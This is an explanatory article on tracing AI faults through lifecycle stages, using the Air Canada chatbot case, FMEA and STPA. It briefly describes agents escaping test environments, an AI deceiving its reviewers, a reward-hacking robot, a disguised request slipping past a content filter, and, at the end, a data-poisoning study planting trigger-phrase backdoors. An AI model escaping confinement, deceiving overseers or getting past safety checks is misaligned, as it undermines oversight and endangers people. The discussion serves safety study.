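# Stage-by-stage analysis of how AI risks are caught or passed on, from data to monitoring

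## What does it mean for an AI risk to be caught or passed on?

Stage-by-stage analysis is a method for tracing mistakes in an AI system from where they enter to where somebody stops them or they do damage. The analyst divides the work of building and running the system into stages, such as collecting data, training a model and monitoring it in use. For each possible mistake, the analyst asks where it would enter, which later check should catch it, and what happens if that check misses it. Engineers have long asked these questions about car factories, nuclear plants and ordinary software. The questions are harder to answer for AI, because a defect in the data can be hard to find among the billions of learned numbers in a model and may surface much later as a fluent wrong answer.

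### A wrong answer about a fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, according to the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a traveller who had already flown could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after travel, and the reply linked to the page with the correct rule. Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price, flew, and asked for the difference back, but the airline refused.

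In February 2023 Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the conversation. In *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*, the lawyer Kirsten Thompson (2024) describes how a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund. A year later British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

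Nobody outside Air Canada seems to know where the chatbot's wrong sentence came from. The tribunal heard no evidence about what kind of program the chatbot was, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, and an airline spokesperson later said that its development predated generative AI. That seems to conflict with an Ars Technica report that Air Canada's chief information officer had described the chatbot as an AI "experiment". Both statements could be true if the program used older machine learning to match questions to prewritten answers. The date fits this explanation, since Moffatt's conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

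McMillan's lawyers say the chatbot may have been a simple rule-based one with an inaccurate or outdated script. In that case, somebody wrote a line incorrectly or forgot to update it when the policy changed, and the error didn't come from a model. If a language model composed the answer, the defect could lie in its training or in the instructions and documents its builders gave it, and a different team should have found it.

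### Fault, failure and harm

A *fault* is a defect in data, training, a prompt, code or a procedure that can lead to wrong behaviour. At Air Canada, it may have been the line in the script. A *failure* is the wrong or unsafe behaviour. In this case, it was the reply Moffatt read on 11 November. *Harm* is the damage to people, property or rights that follows when somebody acts on the failure. Moffatt paid $650.88 more than he would have at the bereavement fare.

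The terms *fault* and *failure* come from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong internal state that may or may not lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The word "adjudged" matters because someone has to decide how far back to trace the cause. In the Air Canada case, one investigator might name the line of script as the fault, while another might name the lack of a procedure for telling the web team about policy changes. Unless they agree on how far back to go, they will record the same event under different stages.

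Each of the three can occur without the next. A fault that has not yet caused an error is *dormant*, and a wrong rule about bereavement fares can stay dormant for as long as no customer asks about them. Even an active fault often produces an error that never reaches the outside of the system. A failure, in turn, does no harm if nobody acts on it. Moffatt could have opened the link and paid no attention to the chatbot. (Had the airline simply honoured the promise, he would have lost nothing, though the cost would then have moved to Air Canada.)

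Avizienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification was inadequate. So a fault can enter before anyone has collected data or written code. When one component fails, its bad output becomes a fault for the next. For example, if a company sells images with wrong labels, its failure becomes a fault in the data for the team that trains a model on them.

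### The stages

A *stage* is a bounded part of a system's life with its own inputs, outputs and responsible people. A *check* is anything meant to detect or stop faults at a stage, such as a data test, a review by a colleague or an automatic monitor. Eight stages are enough for most purposes. The right-hand column below gives a check at each stage that could have caught the wrong fare advice. These checks are hypothetical because the published accounts of the case do not establish which of them, if any, Air Canada had.

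| Stage | What people do there | A check that could have caught the fare advice |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Decide what the system is for and what it must not get wrong | A requirement that the chatbot link to refund rules and never paraphrase them |
| Data | Collect, clean and label the material the system learns from or draws on | A comparison of every statement about fares with the current policy |
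| Training | Fit a model to the data and adjust its behaviour | Refund questions kept out of training and scored against the policy (only if the chatbot learned from data) |
| Prompt and configuration | Write scripts and instructions, choose settings, connect documents and tools | Approval of each answer by the department that owns the policy |
| Pre-release testing | Try the system before the public does | Test questions about claiming after travel |
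| Release decision | Judge whether the test results are good enough | A rule that any contradiction of published policy stops the launch |
| Deployment | Put the system to work among other pages, staff and customers | A comparison of live answers with the pages they link to |
| Monitoring and response | Watch the system in use and act on what turns up | A review of refused refund claims that mention the chatbot |

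Comparing the answer with its own link seems the easiest of these checks, since reading one reply and opening one page was enough to see the contradiction. The airline in effect left that comparison to the customer. It argued before the tribunal that the linked page contained the controlling information, and Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Staff could also have caught the error, but only if it came up in conversation. Moffatt spoke to a representative about the size of the discount, but there was no evidence that they discussed claiming it after the trip, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation by its chatbot*.

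A system that scores loan applications has no prompt, so "prompt and configuration" means settings such as the score above which the bank lends. This is a separate stage because many organisations buy a finished model from another company and make only these choices themselves. The release decision is separate from testing because a manager can launch a system even after testers find a fault.

Published lifecycles divide the process at different points. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages for general-purpose AI. It splits training into pre-training on huge amounts of data and later refinement, and has no separate stage for problem definition or for testing. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, arranges seven phases in a wheel in *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations*. Planning comes first, verification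 and validation have their own phase, and two phases follow release, one for operations and one for evaluating real-world performance. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, places risks in three stages: planning and development, operation, and use.

There is no single correct way to divide the lifecycle, but the choice affects what an analyst can see. If testing and release are treated as one stage, a fault that testers found and managers approved anyway looks the same as a fault that testers missed. A finer division also shows which stages get too little attention. Researchers at MIT used a language model to sort a large collection of AI governance documents by six lifecycle stages defined by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The documents mentioned risks most often at the deployment stage and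 the operation and monitoring stage, rather than at data collection. These counts don't measure where faults arise, but they suggest that people who write rules for AI think about risk mainly at the stages where failures become visible.

Projects also return to earlier stages. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically alternate between refining a model and testing it until they are satisfied with the results. Updates continue after release, and Avizienis and colleagues class all maintenance as development. On that view, the correction Air Canada promised was a small new project that could introduce a fault and needed its own test.

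### What can happen to a fault at a stage

In the best outcome, a check finds the fault and somebody repairs it. For example, an editor compares the script with the fare policy and corrects the line. But finding a fault and repairing it are separate steps, often done by different people, so a fault can be *caught but not acted on*. A tester might log the wrong answer, but the line stays because the product manager decides that bereavement questions are too rare to delay the launch. Air Canada's handling of Moffatt's complaint was partly like this. By February 2023, a representative had acknowledged that the answer was misleading and the airline had noted it for correction, but it kept refusing the refund. The lawyers' accounts give no date for the correction.

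Sometimes the fault remains and a safeguard *blocks its effect*. For example, a filter might hold back every answer about refunds and pass the customer to a human agent. Avizienis and colleagues call this fault tolerance, in contrast to fault removal. Fault tolerance is often the practical choice for learned models, because developers may know that a model misbehaves without knowing how to remove the cause. However, if someone switches off the filter, the fault takes effect again.

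*Masking* looks similar from outside but is more dangerous, because something downstream compensates for the fault and nobody learns that the fault exists. Suppose the refunds desk had quietly paid late claims out of sympathy. No customer would have complained, and the wrong line could have stayed on the website for years, until a new manager told the desk to follow the policy. The payments would have left no record of the error, whereas a filter that blocks an answer can leave a log entry that someone can trace back to the script. In computer hardware, too, masking can hide a gradual loss of the spare capacity that protects the system, so engineers generally combine it with error detection.

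A fault can also be *passed on unchanged*. If a check could have caught the fault but missed it, the fault is an *escape*. If no check existed, or people already knew that the check was too weak, there is a *gap*. Someone at Air Canada may have tested the chatbot on refund questions and overlooked the wrong answer, or nobody may have tested it on them. The finding that the airline lacked reasonable care fits both possibilities, but the airline would need to improve its test if the fault was an escape and create one if there was a gap.

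Lastly, a stage can *amplify* a fault. A developer who uses a language model to write practice questions from a policy document can turn one wrong sentence into hundreds of wrong training examples. Deployment also amplifies a fault by giving the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. The accounts of the Air Canada case concern one customer, and it is unknown how many others read the same advice. Based on the public evidence, the Air Canada error was a *silent failure*, one that triggers no alert and is discovered only through an audit, a complaint or harm.

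### Where the method comes from

Software engineers have counted defects this way for decades. According to Jones (1996), many leading companies had since the 1960s used defect-removal efficiency, the percentage of bugs that reviews, inspections and tests eliminate. A more detailed version records the phase in which each defect was introduced and the phase in which it was found. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) show this as a grid with invented numbers, condensed here to the first three phases.

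| Phase that introduced the defect | Defects | Found in the same phase | Found later, before release | Found by users in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Design | 38 | 14 | 17 | 7 |
| Coding | 98 | 49 | 43 | 6 |

Coding produces by far the most defects in this example, but more than a quarter of requirements defects reach users, compared with about one in sixteen coding defects. A plain count of bugs would not show this difference. The slides also warn that people can count only the defects they detect. The totals therefore omit undiscovered faults, which makes the checks look more effective than they are.

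The worksheet comes from manufacturing, where teams use process failure mode and effects analysis (process FMEA) to examine a production process one step at a time. The US military set out a procedure for analysing failure modes in 1949, and carmakers later applied the technique to their assembly lines. For the step where a worker tightens the wheel bolts, the team writes down a way it could go wrong (a loose bolt), the consequence for the driver, a likely cause such as a worn tool, and the control that should catch the loose bolt before the car moves on. The team then rates each entry to decide what to fix first. An analysis of an AI system can use this row-by-row form almost unchanged, but it is harder to be as exact, because a bolt has a specified torque and few people could specify a good answer to a grieving customer as precisely.

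The picture of layered defences comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how he moved from studying everyday slips to studying industrial disasters. Reason compared organisations to bodies that carry "resident pathogens", weaknesses that lie dormant until they combine with a local mistake. He argued that people can look for these weaknesses before an accident, whereas the mistakes of front-line staff are hard to predict. People who analyse AI risks stage by stage hope to find weaknesses early in the same way. In 1987 the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew the defences as a row of overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese, which Reason used in a simplified version for doctors in 2000. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and harm occurs when the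 holes line up. Bengio and colleagues include a diagram of this kind for AI safeguards.

The Swiss cheese model fits an AI lifecycle less well than its popularity suggests. In the 2000 version, the slices only block hazards that come from elsewhere, whereas a stage such as data or training produces faults as well as checking for them. Reason's earlier drawings fit better because they included the management decisions that create weaknesses at later stages. People also interpret the model differently. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) surveyed 85 volunteers who considered themselves familiar with it, mostly from health-care quality and policy. Of these, 61 understood a slice as a barrier that protects patients, but only 26 recognised that a hole represents a mistake by front-line staff. When asked how to make the system safer, 76 said they would plug a hole and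 27 said they would add a slice.

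## How is a stage-by-stage analysis drawn up?

A stage-by-stage analysis usually produces a table with one fault per row. Most published versions for AI adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet used by carmakers. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the generic procedure in six steps. A team lists what a system has to do, works out how each function could fail, looks for causes, traces the effects, rates the risks and proposes actions. For an AI system, the team must also decide beforehand what the system includes, and work out which checks at later stages could still catch each fault.

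The most detailed public example comes from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, working with the testing company TÜV Rheinland. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (April 2025), adapts the carmakers' worksheet to machine learning (ML) and comes with a partly completed template that anyone can download.

### The boundary and the stages

In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, an online talk from June 2025, Paul Schmitt described drawing a dotted line around the model, with the truck's brakes and the surrounding traffic outside it. An ML FMEA therefore depends on an earlier hazard analysis of the whole truck, which establishes, for example, how bad it is if the model misses a pedestrian. One of Schmitt's co-authors said that, as a safety assessor, he would not be happy with a worksheet that lacked that earlier analysis.

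An analysis can also use other boundaries. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) marks out three scopes along the development process of text-to-image software and analyses each separately. A narrow boundary keeps the work manageable but leaves out whatever lies beyond it. If an analyst at Air Canada had analysed only the chatbot, the table would have had no row for the staff who handled refund claims, although they were well placed to notice the wrong advice.

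Next, the team maps out the stages. Schmitt and colleagues use eleven and describe each as a task that adds something to the model. The table below gives one fault they list for each stage and a measure they suggest against it.

| Step | A fault at this step | A measure against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team asks for too little data | A clear definition of the problem |
| 2. Collect data | Recordings arrive after the season has changed | Limits on season, place and weather |
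| 3. Ingest data | Camera and radar recordings are out of step | Time stamps on every measurement |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt records go into training | An automatic check of each record's format |
| 5. Preprocess data | Missing values distort the data | A standard cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its examples too closely | Repeated tests on data held out of training |
| 7. Tune model | Adjustments help only on familiar data | A separate validation set |
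| 8. Analyze model | One good score hides a weakness | Several different measures |
| 9. Deploy model | Engineers cannot return to an older version | A rollback function |
| 10. Validate model | The test data derive from the training data | Independently collected test data |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Performance declines unnoticed | Monitoring for changes in data and results |

Validation follows deployment in this scheme, where to "deploy" a model means to move it from cloud computers, which have almost unlimited memory, to the processor on the vehicle. Engineers reshape the model to fit the processor, so they have to test it again before it drives the vehicle.

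The drawing should also show hand-overs between teams, because a fault can arise even when each team has done its own part properly. According to Torc, people in the self-driving industry who request data usually pass the request to a different team, and the recordings come from several groups and kinds of vehicle. For example, an engineer who asks for "night driving" may want recordings of unlit country roads but receive a month of recordings from city streets.

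### One fault from cause to owner

To find the faults at a step, the team works through *guide words*, short prompts such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little". For data collection, "too little" brings up rare situations that nobody recorded, and "incorrect" brings up recordings that do not match the request. Schmitt and colleagues list several faults caused by delay, so "too late" is a useful addition. The prompts make the team ask the same questions of every step, including the ones everybody trusts.

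The row on missing values shows how the columns fit together. The template supplies the step, the failure mode (the way the step goes wrong), the cause and the control, and the paper gives the guide word. Each company fills in the rest, so the entries marked with an asterisk are invented examples for a self-driving truck.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Failure mode of the model | Insufficient data preprocessing |
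| Guide word | Missing |
| Pipeline cause | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias |
| Current best practice or control | Standardise data-cleaning procedures |
| Effect on the larger system or customer | The truck fails to recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain* |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 10, 4, 7* |
| Risk priority number | 280* |
| Recommended actions | Count deleted scenes by weather; prepare the test data separately* |
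| Owner | Head of data preparation* |

Suppose heavy rain weakens the signal of the truck's laser scanner, so that some distance measurements come back empty. A program that prepares the recordings deletes every scene with too many empty values. The remaining data look clean, but most of the rainy scenes are gone, and the model learns to recognise pedestrians mainly in dry weather. Here the deletion rule is the fault, missing a pedestrian in the rain is the failure, and a resulting collision is the harm.

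The template has one column for controls, so the analyst needs to add the checks at later steps and ask whether each would detect this fault.

| Step | Check | Would it find the deleted rain scenes? |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocess data | Count of deleted scenes by weather | Yes, if somebody reads the count |
| Train model | Repeated tests on held-out parts of the data | No, because every part lacks the same scenes |
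| Analyze model | Error rates for each kind of weather | Only if enough rainy scenes remain to calculate one |
| Deploy model | Memory and speed on the truck's processor | No |
| Validate model | Independently collected test data | Yes, unless the same program prepared them |
| Analyze model feedback | Comparison of performance in rain and in dry weather | Possibly, after trucks have driven in rain |

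This exercise often shows that fewer checks could have caught the problem than the full list suggests. The tests during training are sound, but they could not have found the missing scenes, so the analyst marks a gap there. If the validation team had independently prepared data from rainy roads and still overlooked the errors, the analyst would mark an escape instead.

The suggested control, a standard cleaning procedure, ensures that everyone treats missing values alike, but if it requires deletion, everyone makes the same mistake. In another row for this step, Schmitt and colleagues pair inadequate feature engineering (a poor choice of the quantities the model learns from) with keeping records of how the data were transformed. Such records help people investigate a problem later, but they don't detect it. An analyst who counts every filled control cell as a check will therefore report too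 few gaps.

Finally, each open row needs an owner. The head of data preparation can change the deletion rule, but the validation team must build the separate test set. If the two actions share one row, the owner should be someone with authority over both teams, or each action should have its own owner and date. Otherwise each team can reasonably assume the other has dealt with the problem.

### Two more steps and new rating criteria

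The 2025 template had no separate step for deciding what the system is for, or for making the labels a model learns from. A team could still record faults in this work, but under headings where nobody would look for them first. During the Torc discussion, one author gave the example of an engineer who blames insufficient training data when the real cause is systematic labelling errors. Collecting more data with the same labelling instructions would only add to the errors.

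*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds two steps to the table. "Step Zero" covers problem definition and a hazard analysis of the larger system, which the earlier method took for granted. A new Step 5 covers the construction of *ground truth*, the answers that developers treat as correct, or of *reward signals*, the scores that a model learns to increase by trial and error. A humanoid robot rewarded only for speed may learn to carry boxes quickly past people's heads. If testers also measure only speed, the robot could pass every later test.

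The follow-up also introduces rating criteria made for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. Ambiguity could arise over how to count failures. A factory that tightens thousands of wheel bolts a day can count the loose ones. But a data team may run its cleaning program only once for each version of a model, so a rating of how often the cleaning goes wrong could refer to projects, records or journeys by the finished truck.

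### Rating the rows

Teams need some way to decide which rows to deal with first. The traditional method gives each row a number from 1 to 10 for occurrence (O), severity (S) and detection (D), where a high detection rating means that people are *unlikely* to notice the failure. The *risk priority number* is the product of the three:

RPN = O × S × D

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, apply this to a hospital in which a scanner produces images of a cancer patient, an AI system marks possible tumours, and doctors interpret the result and decide on treatment. An occurrence of 1 means that a failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and 10 means more than 5%. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophe. A detection rating of 1 stands for a failure that staff almost always notice, while 10 stands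 for one they notice at most a fifth of the time. These are five of the rows:

| Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Human error in interpreting the image | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Improper input to the model | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Error in carrying out the treatment | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The first row scores so high partly because the hospital has no information about the model's robustness, so Mercolli and colleagues assume that it is unreliable. They rate occurrence at only 3 because they do not expect deliberate attacks. The 8 and the 10 reflect the risk that a missed tumour could lead to the wrong treatment without anyone noticing. Improper input gets lower ratings because the hospital's data system should keep out the wrong kind of scan, and the output would probably look wrong if one got through.

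The team first rates each row without counting existing checks, so that familiar safeguards do not bias the judgement. It then counts those checks or adds new ones, and rates again. For example, if a second doctor has to approve each decision, the detection rating for the first row might fall from 10 to 3 and its product from 240 to 72. This improvement comes entirely from the doctors, because the model is as fragile as before. The 3 is a guess until somebody measures how many missed tumours the doctors find.

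The paper questions whether it makes sense to multiply the ratings, and there are good reasons for doubt. The scales are *ordinal*: a 10 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. In the table, improper input scores 30 and an error in carrying out the treatment scores 20, even though the treatment error has the highest possible severity. If the hospital labeled the worst severity level 20 instead of 10 and changed nothing else, the order of the levels would stay the same. But the treatment error would then score 2 × 20 × 1 = 40 and move ahead of improper input, although nobody's view of either risk had changed.

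The occurrence scale has a similar problem. From a rating of 1 to 10, the actual frequency rises more than 500-fold, but the product rises only tenfold. Very different risks can also get the same score. Human error in the table scores 120, and so would a trivial nuisance rated 2 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 10 for detection. The thousand possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products.

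This arithmetic understates rare catastrophes most. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of an AI system that learns to deceive its human reviewers during training. They describe the severity of this failure as catastrophic, its occurrence as low but not zero and its detection as extremely unlikely, and they expect an extreme score. On the hospital's scales, however, an occurrence of 1 would give 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 and an occurrence of 2 would give 200, both below the tumour detector's score.

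The motor industry has moved away from multiplying the three ratings. According to ReliaMag's *How to Perform FMEA*, the handbook that the American and German industry associations published together in 2019 replaced the product with *action priority* tables because of its mathematical problems. A team looks up its combination of severity, occurrence and detection and reads off a high, medium or low priority for action, with severity counting most. The tables depend on their writers' judgements about the combinations, which are easier to dispute openly than judgements built into a formula. But the tables cannot correct a bad rating, and two teams may well rate the same fault differently. The 2025 ML FMEA template still has a column for the product, called the risk priority number. A team that uses it can limit the effect of the number's flaws by reviewing every row with a severity of 9 or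 10, whatever the product.

### Rows for systems built on language models

A company that builds on a language model often did not train it, and its most likely faults come from elsewhere, such as the instructions in a prompt, documents the system looks up, the outside software it operates (its *tools*), or an update by the supplier. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose an "AI-FMEA" for such systems. It has columns for the failure mode, the level at which it occurs, typical causes, the signals that could reveal it, and controls, but no 1-to-10 ratings.

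Their example of a maintenance assistant shows why the extra rows matter. The assistant retrieves an outdated repair procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed, since the search found a relevant document, the model summarised it faithfully and the technician followed the advice. The table below applies the signals and controls from the AI-FMEA to faults that such an assistant might have.

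| Where the fault enters | Example | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A new instruction works only for questions in one particular wording | Answers change when testers rephrase a question | Tests with several wordings; a safe fallback answer |
| Retrieved document | The collection still contains last year's procedure | The answer contradicts another source or cites none | A check of each document's origin and date |
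| Tool call | The assistant orders parts for the wrong machine | The target does not match the task | Minimal permissions; human confirmation; a way to undo the order |
| Supplier's model update | The new model leaves out a warning that the old one gave | Errors on a fixed set of test questions | Renewed tests before the company switches models |

The AI-FMEA has no row for the supplier's update, but elsewhere in the paper Pan and colleagues say that whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, the company should document the change and retest the parts it affects. In practice, every row therefore needs to list the versions its evidence applies to. A test of one model in March is weak evidence about a different model in April, even if the supplier sells both under the same name. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the company cannot retest before the change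 takes effect, and the analyst should mark a gap.

An incident involving *agents*, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, can also span several rows. The AI-FMEA has four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent decides and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network or organisation around it. In some cybersecurity tests, agents escaped the closed test environment, kept going and affected real systems while oversight was weak. Pan and colleagues place parts of that event at all four levels. They treat the Air Canada case as mainly a component failure, but an analyst who traced the wrong answer to a missing procedure for policy changes would place it at the organisational level.

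Their treatment of probability is more careful than the older rating product. They write the risk of a violation, such as an unauthorised action, as

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The first term is the probability that a violation happens, and the second is the average severity when it does. Multiplying them makes sense because a probability of 0.02 is twice a probability of 0.01, provided that severity is also measured on a scale where double the number means double the severity, such as money lost. An average can still mislead when most violations are harmless and a few are disastrous, which Pan and colleagues say is common with agents.

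They also warn against multiplying the reliability of components as if they failed independently. Suppose two automatic reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous tool calls. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1%, but if they run on the same language model and misunderstand the same requests, both could miss the full 10%. The second reviewer may then add little protection, even though the table lists two checks.

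### What happens after the output

Ten of the eleven steps in the 2025 ML FMEA take place before the model is deployed. For the period after deployment, carmakers have a supplementary worksheet, which IBM describes as an assessment of how well a system monitors its performance and responds to failures in use. But the worksheet concerns the system's own response, and in a hospital much depends on what people do with the system's answer.

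Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) use five stages in *From model failure to system harm*. The first covers everything that goes wrong before a model produces an output, and the second covers the model's behaviour. The other three cover how staff respond, what changes in care, and the harm that may follow. Each stage has a *gate*, a control point that sets out what to measure, who is accountable and what triggers a response.

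| Stage | Examples of what to measure | Accountable | When to escalate | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | Missing data; disagreement about labels | Developer, data steward, clinical owner | An unexplained shift in the data | Hold deployment and revalidate |
| AI behaviour | Local performance; errors by patient group | Model owner, hospital | Results outside the agreed limits | Restrict use or return to an older version |
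| Human workflow | How often staff accept wrong advice; time spent checking | Workflow owner, clinical leaders | Unsafe reliance or too many alerts | Redesign the work and retest |
| Decision or system effect | Referrals; waiting times | Clinical service, operations, safety staff | Demand exceeds capacity | Change the threshold or add capacity |
| Downstream harm | Harm and near misses per use | Safety team, system owner, developer | A serious or repeated event | Contain, report and correct, or withdraw |

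The fourth stage can reveal a problem that does not fit easily into the ML FMEA. For example, a screening model may correctly identify more patients who need a specialist. If the specialists cannot see them all, waiting times grow and some patients come to harm, even though every prediction was right and no pipeline step was faulty. The hospital can change the referral threshold or hire more specialists, but it must first measure the queue.

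The clinical table also assigns more responsibility than the ML FMEA, where an owner only has a recommended action to complete. The owner of a gate has to keep watching and respond when something crosses a limit. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest reviewing the human workflow before deployment, soon after it and whenever the workflow changes. They leave the limits to each hospital, because an acceptable delay or error rate depends on its staff, its patients and the alternatives. Until a hospital has chosen numbers, "unsafe reliance" and "too many alerts" cannot trigger a response. Sebin and Karaman Sebin support the stages with clinical studies but say that nobody has yet tested the scheme prospectively.

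The clinical version is the better starting point for a hospital that buys a finished model, because the hospital controls the last three stages and can see little of the first. A developer needs the finer division of data and training, because the heading "upstream vulnerability" is too broad to help locate a fault such as a rule that deletes rainy scenes.

### Harm without a broken part

All these tables follow a fault from one place to the next. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's performance) that this is often the wrong way to understand accidents. Drawing on research into disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, they describe safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers, incentives and habits. Parts that each meet their specification can still combine to cause an accident,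 as correct predictions and full waiting rooms did in the screening example.

They also describe organisations in which checks work but make no difference. A stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, and a run on its deposits followed. A stage-by-stage table would have shown a fault, a suitable check and a successful detection.

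A careful analyst can answer part of this objection by recording that a fault was caught but not acted on, treating the release decision as a separate stage with its own owner, and listing "pressure to launch" as a cause. But a table's rows encourage people to consider faults one at a time, while pressure to launch affects many rows at once. It shortens data cleaning, cuts testing and makes managers more willing to accept a poor result. Three checks that seemed separate may therefore all be weakened by the same deadline.

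Kroll and colleagues also worry that documentation can become a ritual that gives an impression of safety, and that a large volume of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none. They still want records that let people trace a system's behaviour back to the decisions behind it, with reviews at particular stages and hand-overs, which is close to what a good table provides. Their objection applies most strongly to a table that a team completes once, for an auditor, after making all the important decisions.

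*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems such as aircraft, starts from this view of accidents. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which can be a person, a department or a program, gives instructions and receives feedback about their effect. The analyst then looks for *unsafe control actions*. These include failing to give a needed instruction, giving one in the wrong circumstances, giving it too early or too late, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Finally, the analyst explains why a reasonable controller might act that way. The cause is often missing or wrong feedback.

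Touzet and colleagues sketch an example of a company that offers a language model to the public. An automatic policy program decides which answers to allow, and a human team monitors the system in use and can overrule the program. A user disguises a request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, the program authorises the answer, and the team overrules it too late. The authorisation and the late override are both unsafe control actions. An FMEA could include a row for the program's mistake, but the delay arises from the interaction between the program and the team, so an analyst who examines each separately may miss it.

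The Air Canada case, with some hypothetical details, shows the difference on a smaller scale. With an FMEA, a team would examine the chatbot's script under the guide word "incorrect" and could find the outdated line about refunds. With STPA, it would draw the fares department as a controller of what the website tells customers, and ask how that department learns what the chatbot says. If refused refund claims never reach the department, the feedback is missing. Correcting the line would solve the problem until the policy next changed, but without that feedback other wrong answers would remain.

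STPA can also miss problems within a step that its diagram shows as a single box. In a diagram of a trucking company, "data preparation" may be one box that receives requests and delivers clean recordings. The analyst would have to study the work inside that box to notice a program that deletes scenes with too many empty values. An FMEA team routinely examines that program, because it has to ask what could be missing at every step.

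The two methods can use the same material. *Beyond the ML Model* uses interviews with developers and workshops with artists for both an FMEA and an STPA of the same image-generation process. It makes sense for a team with limited time to draw the control loops first, since they show which people and departments belong inside the boundary and which losses deserve the highest severity. The team can then work through the stages row by row and return to the loops whenever several rows depend on the same person, model or deadline.

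## How does a fault get from one stage to the next?

An analyst who fills in a row has to predict which later checks will find the fault. Many of these predictions are guesses, but researchers have followed what happens to several kinds of fault. Some traced the damage back to its cause. Others inserted a known fault on purpose, called a *seeded fault*, and looked for where it came out. Seeding gives firmer evidence because the researcher knows where the fault entered and can run the same system without it, but tracing gives a better idea of the faults that occur in ordinary work.

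### From data into the model

For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems in high-stakes fields, such as health and credit, in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The researchers used the term *data cascade* for a chain of later problems that starts with a problem in the data. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

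The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% reported, began when a system was used in physical conditions messier than those in its data. For example, a camera might shift slightly in the wind, or dust might settle on a sensor. These cascades also took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and usually appeared after the system was in use. Cascades also began because developers had to make decisions about data in a field they didn't know well, which 43.4% reported.

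The developers did have checks, but these were mostly scores such as accuracy. A model that fitted its data would get a good score even if the data no longer resembled the world outside. The 92% is the share of people, not of faults, and covers those who remembered a cascade. The study did not count the data faults that people noticed and quickly repaired, so it can't provide a miss rate for any check.

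In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) deliberately planted faulty documents in the training text of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

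This is surprising because one would expect a large amount of clean text to dilute a small amount of bad text. An ordinary test before release would miss the fault, since the models behave normally until somebody types the trigger. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiment does not show how many would have survived a data filter. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to plant, and a subtler one might need more documents.

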